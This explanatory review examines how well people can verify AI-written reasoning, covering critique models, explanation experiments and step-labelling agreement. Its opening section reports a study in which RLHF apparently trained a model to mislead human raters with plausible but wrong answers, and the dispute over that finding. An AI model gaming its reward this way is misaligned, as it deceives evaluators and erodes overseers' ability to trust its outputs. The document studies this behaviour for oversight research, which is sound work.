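Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens during training. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

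Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general feedback, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it around 50%. The score no longer improved while accuracy fell. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with human raters. They found milder flaws of the same kind in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

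Their own results show that the missing text, which they blame for the original pattern, can't fully explain it. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the score still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. Some of the original pattern may have come from the older model or other details of the setup.

Wen and colleagues replied to the critique on the web forum LessWrong, saying that shortened inputs are common in practice. They withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their conclusion, but accept that it is debatable where unintended deception begins.

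The dispute over why the model learned to mislead doesn't change the finding that raters accepted many more wrong outputs when those outputs were consistent and well presented. It is still unclear how often normal training produces such outputs. If developers give both the model and its scorer the information they need, telling the truth may be the easier way for the model to get a high score. But a scorer of long derivations may lack that information even when it sees the whole text, because it may be unable to follow the argument.

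### Help from a model that criticises

Another approach leaves the solution unchanged and gives the reader a list of possible faults. It rests on the assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find. In the cosine example, a reader might not question the false identity but could quickly confirm an objection that tests it at 30°. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study also gave readers objections, but with arguments for the answer as well.

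Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's criticisms help people find faults in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. A typical fault was describing the setting as a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game. OpenAI's labellers had no time limit and wrote down every fault they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

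For the experiment, some labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a planted fault that was meant to be hard to detect. Unaided readers found 27% of these faults, and readers with the model's criticisms found 45%, each with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. These labellers also judged whether each of the other objections to their summaries was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With model criticism |
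|---|---|---|
| Intended faults found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With help, readers raised more criticisms in total and the share that were valid hardly changed, so they also raised more invalid ones. That works out to about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help and 0.39 with it. Readers edited only 15% of the model's criticisms that they used. Some may have adopted them without much scrutiny, or they may have rejected the bad ones and seen no need to rewrite the good ones.

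Readers found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries that a model had written in the normal way when they had no help, and in 78% when they had help. With help, their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove readers had become more accurate, because persuasive but mistaken criticism would have the same effect, so they also tested summaries with known faults.

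Most of the model's criticisms concerned things the summary had left out. This is encouraging, because readers in the moral-judgment experiment were much worse at noticing omissions than contradictions. But a reader can confirm that a summary omits a fact by looking at the passage, whereas confirming that a proof omits a necessary condition requires understanding why the argument needs it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code rather than summaries. In code, as in a derivation, an error in one line can affect everything after it. The researchers trained a model to criticise code and compared it with paid contractors. The model found more bugs than the contractors did. On code with errors that language models had made naturally, its criticisms were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also found hundreds of errors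 in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code.

The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they contributed mainly by filtering out bad objections. This still improves sensitivity, because it reduces false alarms while keeping the hit rate about the same.

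Readers of a difficult derivation may not be able to filter objections as well as programmers can. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, but someone who can't follow a proof has no similar test and might accept a false objection as easily as a false step.

False objections also matter more when errors are rare. Every misleading summary in Saunders and colleagues' experiment contained a fault, which helps explain why 71% of the aided readers' criticisms were valid. If only one derivation in ten had an error, and readers raised invalid criticisms at the same rate for sound and flawed derivations, only about 20% of aided readers' criticisms would be valid. The share would be almost the same without help, about 21%, but aided readers would have roughly two-thirds more criticisms to work through.

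## Experiments that compare answers with and without their steps

Most of the experiments so far showed every reader some working, so they can't establish whether people judge an answer better with the steps than without them. Testing this requires a comparison group who see only the answer. Palod and colleagues ran the closest test of this kind for derivations. Three other teams have studied shorter explanations, mostly of factual answers.

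### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The graduates were supposed to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems, so any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would have to come mainly from the material on the screen.

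Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict, and the researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes. Participants were split into five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

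One four-option problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 chose the correct option, π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 states a symmetry rule, derives it again to check that it always holds, and then integrates by parts. The two-sided text summarizes this argument and then lists possible mistakes, such as treating x² cos x as an odd function. It doesn't identify any mistake that R1 made, so a reader still has to work out whether the objections apply.

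The table gives the published results, along with d′ (discrimination) and c (leaning towards accepting), calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
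| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

### Did the traces create false trust?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that they increase false trust compared with showing only the answer. Their figures don't support this. False trust was highest in the answer-only group and lower with every kind of explanation. People who saw traces accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw no steps, but many more of the right ones. If the traces had only been persuasive, they should have increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

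In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's high false trust to its members' limited knowledge. But they assigned participants to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. If those groups did better, the explanations probably helped them. The researchers also say that only the two-sided arguments led readers to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group did, but the summaries did this too.

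The traces seem to have made readers more lenient, since c rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For wrong answers, this leniency may have cancelled out the benefit of better discrimination. If readers of traces had kept the answer-only group's threshold, then at a d′ of 0.57 they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the rates for the two-sided arguments.

These results are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44% to 64% with traces, and from 37% to 57% with arguments for and against. Compared with the answer alone, arguments for and against could have done anything from reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 21 percentage points to increasing it by 7. The gain in d′ from traces is 0.41, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.92. These calculations treat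 every judgment as independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Showing people reasoning traces increased their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points (interval 2 to 28) compared with showing the answer alone. This is the clearest difference between the two groups, but it is one of many possible comparisons, so it could be due to chance. To reliably detect a fall from 54% to 47% in the acceptance of wrong answers, researchers would need about 730 judgments of wrong answers in each group, or more than 180 people per group judging four each.

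### Readers who knew the answer and readers who didn't

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct.

| Participant's own view | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
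| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without any explanation. They had also written down their own answer first, so they could compare it with R1's. But the figures for this group are unreliable, since some of them could be based on as few as 11 judgments.

On the other problems, readers who saw only the answer did no better than guessing. Traces raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, the study's best evidence that steps can help someone who can't solve the problem. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure of themselves, but among participants who couldn't solve the problem at all, traces led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower false trust (43.9% compared with 45.9%).

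### Feeling that an explanation helped

After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83.0%), although the model that wrote them was not given R1's reasoning, and least often for the traces (56.5%), the only texts R1 produced while working out its answer.

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how often people accepted answers in each case.

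| Explanation | Rated helpful: right accepted | Rated helpful: wrong accepted | Rated unhelpful: right accepted | Rated unhelpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| One-sided | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| For and against | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful, and in those cases they judged 67% of the answers correctly. Palod and colleagues suggest that readers were more accurate there because most of the answers happened to be wrong, but only 49 of the 87 were, so rejecting them all would have been correct just 56% of the time. With two-sided arguments, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only when they found the text helpful.

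Participants rated the traces after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided its answer was wrong. Even so, their ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They called the trace helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 84 and 82. Readers who feel they have understood a derivation have therefore learned little about whether its answer is right, at least when the problem is beyond their ability.

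### Longer explanations, greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions.

In one experiment, with 179 of these people, the explanations varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest texts contained only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations.

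Long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and their statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one.

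The study's design made it harder than usual to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model wrote confident, moderate and doubtful versions of each explanation, regardless of how likely its answer was to be right, and the tone strongly influenced readers. The instructions about tone also made some of the reasoning worse. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, the model wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. The study is therefore strong evidence that longer explanations raise readers' confidence, but weaker evidence that ordinary steps contain nothing useful.

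Readers did little better with ordinary explanations, reaching an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60 in a separate experiment. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the models' information about whether the answers were right. When the researchers analysed only the explanations whose tone matched the model's probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better than those who didn't (0.600 compared with 0.579 for one of the models).

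Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations more directly. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw both right and wrong AI answers, some with a one-paragraph explanation and some without. Half the responses had links to sources, but the next table covers only those without links.

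| AI's answer | Agreed, no explanation | Agreed, with explanation | Confidence out of 7, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 5.26 |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 4.92 | 5.47 |

Explanations made people readier to agree with the AI and more confident, whether or not it was right. People still spent only about a minute on each question. By the formulas used above, c clearly rose, from 0.61 to 0.86, while d′ went from −0.33 to −0.17, a change that could easily be due to chance. Both d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

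The effect on leniency is therefore similar to the one in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence for better discrimination is weaker, perhaps partly because of the kind of explanation used. Kim and colleagues asked a model to explain why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so their texts are closest to the one-sided explanations. The texts also consisted mostly of facts that a reader couldn't confirm by reasoning alone.

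Readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still usually accepted it. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction. The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, began with "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with these self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Park and colleagues found something similar in their moral-judgment experiment, where trust depended more on whether people agreed with the verdict than on whether the reasoning was sound.

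Links to sources worked better. When answers came without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and slightly increased agreement with right ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people use ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT had to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and it assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first and found the error only after checking sources. Rereading the doubling would not have revealed the error, because the calculation took the board size for granted.

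### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when an explanation supports the wrong conclusion. They asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, and half were false. Each worker judged 20 of them. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations supported the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

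The table shows how often workers were correct, separating the claims that ChatGPT's one-sided explanation got right from those it got wrong.

| What workers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

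Overall, workers with one-sided explanations were correct 74% of the time, about the same as those who read the Wikipedia passages (73%). They took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passage readers. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages didn't reliably fix this, even though workers took the time to read them.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the harm may have come from the verdict.

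If these accuracies stayed the same for other mixtures of claims, people would do better with one-sided explanations when the AI was right more than 60% of the time, and with two-sided ones (arguments for and against) when it was right less often. Palod and colleagues set R1's accuracy at 50%, which favours the two-sided format. With that format, users of a much more accurate model might lose more by doubting right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones. Two-sided explanations may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences, as it would for a lemma that a whole proof depends on.

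Si and colleagues asked the workers how they had reached their verdicts. When workers with one-sided explanations rejected a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7%). One explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then listed facts that confirmed it. Workers with two-sided arguments most often compared how convincing the two sides sounded (41.8%). In another 26.9% of cases, both sides supported the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one.

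These clues depend on the model arguing badly. ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. In its supporting argument it simply asserted that he did, and in its opposing argument it correctly ranked him fifth. Some workers chose the wrong side. A stronger model would presumably make fewer obvious mistakes when arguing for a false conclusion, so readers could benefit much less from comparing two arguments by how convincing they sound.

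### When a reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a general reason for such mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their view, it matters much less for a single decision whether the explanation makes the AI's reasoning understandable or describes it faithfully.

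Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call evidence like this, which can be hard to find but is easy to check, a certificate. With good certificates, even a weak AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is correct 80% of the time working with an AI that is correct only 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, the pair will be correct 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% of the time.

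The maze also shows the limits of the idea. If the drawn route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit proves very little, because the reader also needs to know the shortest routes to the other two.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five cases they judged that the explanation made verification possible, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The results fit the theory closely, perhaps too closely, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. One of the three exceptions used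 written reasons for answers to logic questions, which Fok and Weld classed as not allowing verification, although they are the explanations in the table that most resemble derivations.

If a reader can confirm that every step of a complete derivation is valid, the answer must be right, and confirming a step is usually easier than thinking of it. But a wrong step shows only that the argument fails, not that the answer is wrong. A reader who then rejects the answer may be rejecting a correct result, and one who wants to know whether the answer is right has to repair the argument or start again.

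Whether a derivation works as a certificate depends on the reader. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, so Fok and Weld's theory predicts that the steps would help them little. The apparent gain from traces is too uncertain to count strongly against the theory, which also allows for partial verification. Someone who doesn't know the symmetry rule for the integral could still check some of the algebra or notice a contradiction.

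The text also has to contain the steps that need checking, so shortening a derivation can make it easier to read but harder to verify. The summary of R1's trace for the integral includes the symmetry rule and a mention of integration by parts, but it replaces the working with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader can't check it. The full trace includes the calculations, but it is much longer and mixes them with doubts and repetitions.

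In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five studies of maze tasks with 731 participants, the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for good performance all affected how much people relied on wrong advice. Palod and colleagues' participants had little financial incentive to check. Guessing would have earned them an average bonus of $1, and the trace group's 60% accuracy would have earned about $1.20.

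The undergraduates who checked grade-school word problems failed to name the faulty step in about a third of the wrong solutions when these were shown as plain text, even though the steps were short, complete and well within their abilities. Readers don't always verify a derivation, even when they are able to.

Sometimes the quickest way to check an answer is to bypass the derivation. For the integral, a reader with some calculus could notice that x² cos x never exceeds about 0.55 between −π/2 and π/2, and that dividing by 1 + eˣ only makes it smaller. The interval is about 3.14 long, so the integral must be less than 1.8. R1's answer is about 0.47, and the other three options are all larger than 4. This check takes less time than reading the trace, but it settles the question only because the exam listed possible answers.

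Fok and Weld's claim that faithfulness hardly matters seems right for a reader who checks every step, since a derivation's validity does not depend on how the model found it. The claim is less convincing for a reader who can check only parts of the text and looks for signs of trouble in the rest, such as a contradiction or a reversal. Those signs are useful only if they reflect difficulty in solving the problem, and a separate model that writes up the answer afterwards may not preserve them.

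## What step-level labelling and proof grading show

AI developers and researchers also pay people to check large numbers of derivations, by marking steps or grading whole proofs. These checkers are better prepared than most participants in the experiments. They usually have to pass a test or have a record in mathematics competitions. They follow written rules and can usually compare the AI's work with a known solution. Many projects have two or more people check the same derivation, which shows how often careful readers disagree.

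### Why developers pay for step labels

A developer who only cares about final answers can check them against an answer key without a human reader. Labelling steps takes far more labour because someone has to read the solution. Developers use the labels to train a process reward model, a separate model that estimates whether the steps so far are correct. They use its scores to choose among several solutions, or as rewards when they further train the model that writes the solutions.

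Uesato and colleagues found that step labels made little difference to final answers on grade-school problems, and checked whether the labels reduced errors in the steps. Their model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. When they chose a solution by majority vote on the answer, 11.4% of the chosen solutions with right answers contained an error in the steps. The share fell to 3.5% when they chose with a scorer trained on step labels, and to 4.4% with a scorer trained only on final answers, so the step labels added little on these easy problems.

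Step labels should matter more for proofs, which have no answer key. When a problem has one, developers can label a step automatically by having a model finish the solution from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Hard2Verify* points out that this shows whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. Zheng and colleagues tested several existing process reward models, some trained on automatic labels. On competition problems, these models did worse than one they trained themselves on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues published with *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

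PRM800K contains model-written solutions to competition problems, with steps labelled positive, negative or neutral under Lightman and colleagues' scheme. In the test set from the second phase, every solution stops at its first wrong step. This avoids the question of what "correct" means after an error, but makes the data less useful for studying how people read a whole flawed solution. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K's test data that they could use to measure how well a checker finds errors.

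### Finding people who can do it

Uesato and colleagues gave 91 candidates a test before letting them label anything. Each candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions to grade-school problems. The test used solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on where the mistake was. Only 21 candidates joined the pool of labellers.

If every candidate had the same chance of finding each mistake, a pass rate of 23% would mean that chance was about 44%. More likely, some candidates found nearly all the mistakes and others were careless, struggled with the mathematics or misunderstood the task. Four solutions are also too few to separate good labellers from mediocre ones, since someone who finds 60% of mistakes would pass almost half the time.

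Some weak labellers did get through. Uesato and colleagues had two people label each problem in a fifth of the training set, and 4 of the 21 labellers agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. The researchers checked these disagreements and found that the four had typically made errors. They removed all four, along with 21% of the data.

The remaining labellers agreed on the first mistake in 92% of solutions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is slightly too high, because they measured it on the same problems they had used to decide whom to remove. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.915. Its formula is

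κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The solutions had about six steps on average. Two people guessing at random, with equal chances of choosing each of six steps or "no mistake", would agree 14% of the time. An observed agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.91, close to the published value.

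### How 87% agreement can mean so little

Uesato and colleagues also had pairs of labellers check solutions with right answers, to measure how often these contain a process error. The labellers agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct, but kappa was only 0.34.

Agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.34 can both hold because labellers accepted most of these solutions. The figures are consistent with two labellers who each find a mistake in about 11% of solutions. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.889² of the solutions and both reject 0.111², so they would agree on 80.3% by chance. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.34.

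The table shows what this would look like for 1,000 solutions, assuming that the two labellers are equally strict.

| | Second labeller finds no mistake | Second labeller finds a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller finds no mistake | 824 | 65 |
| First labeller finds a mistake | 65 | 46 |

When one labeller objects to a solution, the other objects only about 40% of the time. Most of their agreement is on solutions that both accept.

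The results for individual models show the same pattern. Across the ten models Uesato and colleagues tested, at least one labeller found a mistake in an average of 13.6% of solutions, but both did in only 2.4%. The paper's best model has a process-error rate of 3.4%. At least one labeller objected to 6.8% of its solutions, but they never both rejected the same one. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Larger differences are more credible because they appear whether one labeller or both must object for a solution to count as having an error.

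Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on the labellers' skill. Suppose two labellers each catch 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones, independently of each other. If half the solutions are flawed, they agree 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. If 8% are flawed, agreement rises to 89%, but kappa falls to 0.42.

Agreement between labellers also doesn't establish how accurate they were. An agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.34 could arise if 5% of solutions are flawed and each labeller catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 7% of the correct ones, in which case most rejections are mistaken. The same figures could arise if 23% of solutions are flawed and each labeller catches only 44% of these but rejects almost no correct ones. Researchers would need planted errors or a more reliable check to find out which is closer to the truth.

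Uesato and colleagues think agreement was lower on these solutions because a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while a process error behind a right answer can be subtle. The reference solution probably matters too. Labellers could see from it when an answer was wrong, so they knew there was a mistake to find, but they had no such clue when the answer was right.

Some of the mistakes behind right answers are easy to see once someone points them out. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, for a total of 65, which leaves him 55 short. The model wrongly adds the four numbers to 55 and subtracts that from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number of crates he sold, subtracts again, and gets the correct answer of 55.

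Other objections from labellers are doubtful. Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen solutions that labellers had rejected despite their correct final answers. The researchers would have accepted one of the five, which a labeller had marked wrong because of a blank line before the final answer.

### Experts who needed the answer

For ProcessBench, the source of the cosine example, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Most of the problems came from competitions. The experts only had to find the first error in a solution, not solve the problem themselves, but when they weren't sure how to solve it, they hesitated and labelled more slowly and less reliably. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check each step.

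Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but these experts had trouble separating the two tasks. Someone who knows how a problem should be solved can tell which steps need scrutiny. A person who asks an AI to solve a new problem has no reference solution, so they would probably do worse than the ProcessBench results, even with the same expertise.

Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three experts had given the same verdict. The table shows how often the first three agreed on the solutions the researchers kept. The dissent rows give the share of all verdicts that differed from the final label, calculated from how many experts each solution needed.

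| | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three agreed, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three agreed, correct solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Dissenting verdicts, flawed solutions | 13% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Dissenting verdicts, correct solutions | 2% | 4% | 7% | 8% |
| Average steps, flawed solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
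| Average steps, correct solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |

On flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems, which are at Olympiad level, about one expert verdict in five differed from the final label, even though the experts had the reference solution. Some of these experts may have noticed an error but blamed a different step. The need to choose the same step also partly explains why agreement was lower on flawed solutions than on correct ones, where experts agree if they find no error.

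The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always for this reason, so the agreement rates in the table are higher than they would be if they covered every solution the experts read. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions the researchers kept, but only about 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones.

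The discarded solutions may be the most useful ones for learning which errors people miss. Some probably had an unclear first error, such as a vague claim that only becomes false when a later step uses it. Others may have contained an error that only one or two of the five experts noticed. Benchmark builders have good reason to leave such cases out, because they need reliable labels to score models, but a person checking a derivation has to judge it even when that is hard.

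Zheng and colleagues also removed the fewer than 1% of solutions in which the answer was wrong but the experts had agreed on "no error". At least three experts must have accepted each one, so unless the reference answer was wrong, they all missed an error, even though they could have compared the final answers. Most of these were solutions to Olympiad-level problems. A group of experts can also miss an error in a solution that reaches the right answer, but the researchers had no simple way to detect that.

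### Right answers with wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Among those with right answers, the share that contained a process error rose steeply with the difficulty of the problems:

- 3.5% for grade-school problems (7 of 200 solutions).
- 18.8% for MATH.
- 32.2% for OlympiadBench.
- 51.8% for Omni-MATH (259 of 500 solutions).

For the hardest problems, then, a correct answer was almost no evidence that the derivation was sound. A student who checked the AI's answer against the back of the book and then learned the method from its solution would be learning from a flawed derivation about half the time.

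The exact shares depend on what the experts counted as an error and on which solutions the researchers discarded. If experts often disagreed about subtle errors behind right answers, many of those solutions would be missing from the count. But the increase is far too large to be due to chance, and Zheng and colleagues saw it in all the models they tested.

These models were Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than current systems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on problems with known final answers and had people check the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when its proofs also had to be correct, but OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Better models can therefore still reach right answers through unsound derivations, and two models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ greatly in how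 reliable their steps are.

### Length or difficulty?

Harder problems usually have longer solutions, so either difficulty or length could explain the falling agreement in ProcessBench. Omni-MATH solutions have more steps than solutions to grade-school problems and use mathematics that fewer people know.

Comparing OlympiadBench with Omni-MATH offers a rough way to separate the two. Omni-MATH solutions are slightly shorter on average, yet the first three experts agreed on them about 5 percentage points less often, whether the solutions were flawed or correct. Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers were also much more likely to contain process errors. Length can't explain these differences, unless the steps in Omni-MATH solutions contain more reasoning.

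The evidence on agreement is modest, since each of the two differences, taken alone, could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that length is harmless. To test that, researchers would have to compare long and short solutions to equally difficult problems, and none of these solutions is very long. Fewer than one in ten has 15 or more steps.

ProcessBench is also limited because many first errors come early, in the first four steps of the grade-school and MATH solutions and between the second and sixth steps of the Olympiad-level ones. An expert who reads in order and stops at the first error may therefore read only a small part of a flawed solution, so the results provide little evidence about whether that expert would still be reading carefully at step 70.

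### Ninety minutes for nine steps

*Hard2Verify* used stronger models and much more labour. Its researchers collected 80 recent competition problems, most of them requiring a proof or another open-ended answer, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, judged every step.

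Each *Hard2Verify* solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the slowest took up to four hours. For a typical solution of about nine steps, grading alone took nearly 10 minutes per step, compared with 9 to 16 seconds per step for the undergraduates who checked grade-school solutions in the planted-error experiment. The *Hard2Verify* annotators also had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

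The work took so long because the instructions required detailed checks. When a step used a known theorem, annotators had to confirm that all its conditions held and that the model had stated and applied its conclusion correctly. When a solution said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. Mathematicians looked for these unstated reasons when they read short proofs, and hurried readers tend to miss them.

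In the published examples, annotators found such gaps in the work of strong models. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An automatic checker accepted both steps.

After one annotator had labelled a solution, reviewers checked the labels and resolved disagreements in three rounds. This should make the final labels more reliable, but a poor measure of what one reader can do. A reviewer who starts from someone else's label may also be less likely to question it than someone reading the solution afresh, so three reviews probably improve reliability less than three independent readings would.

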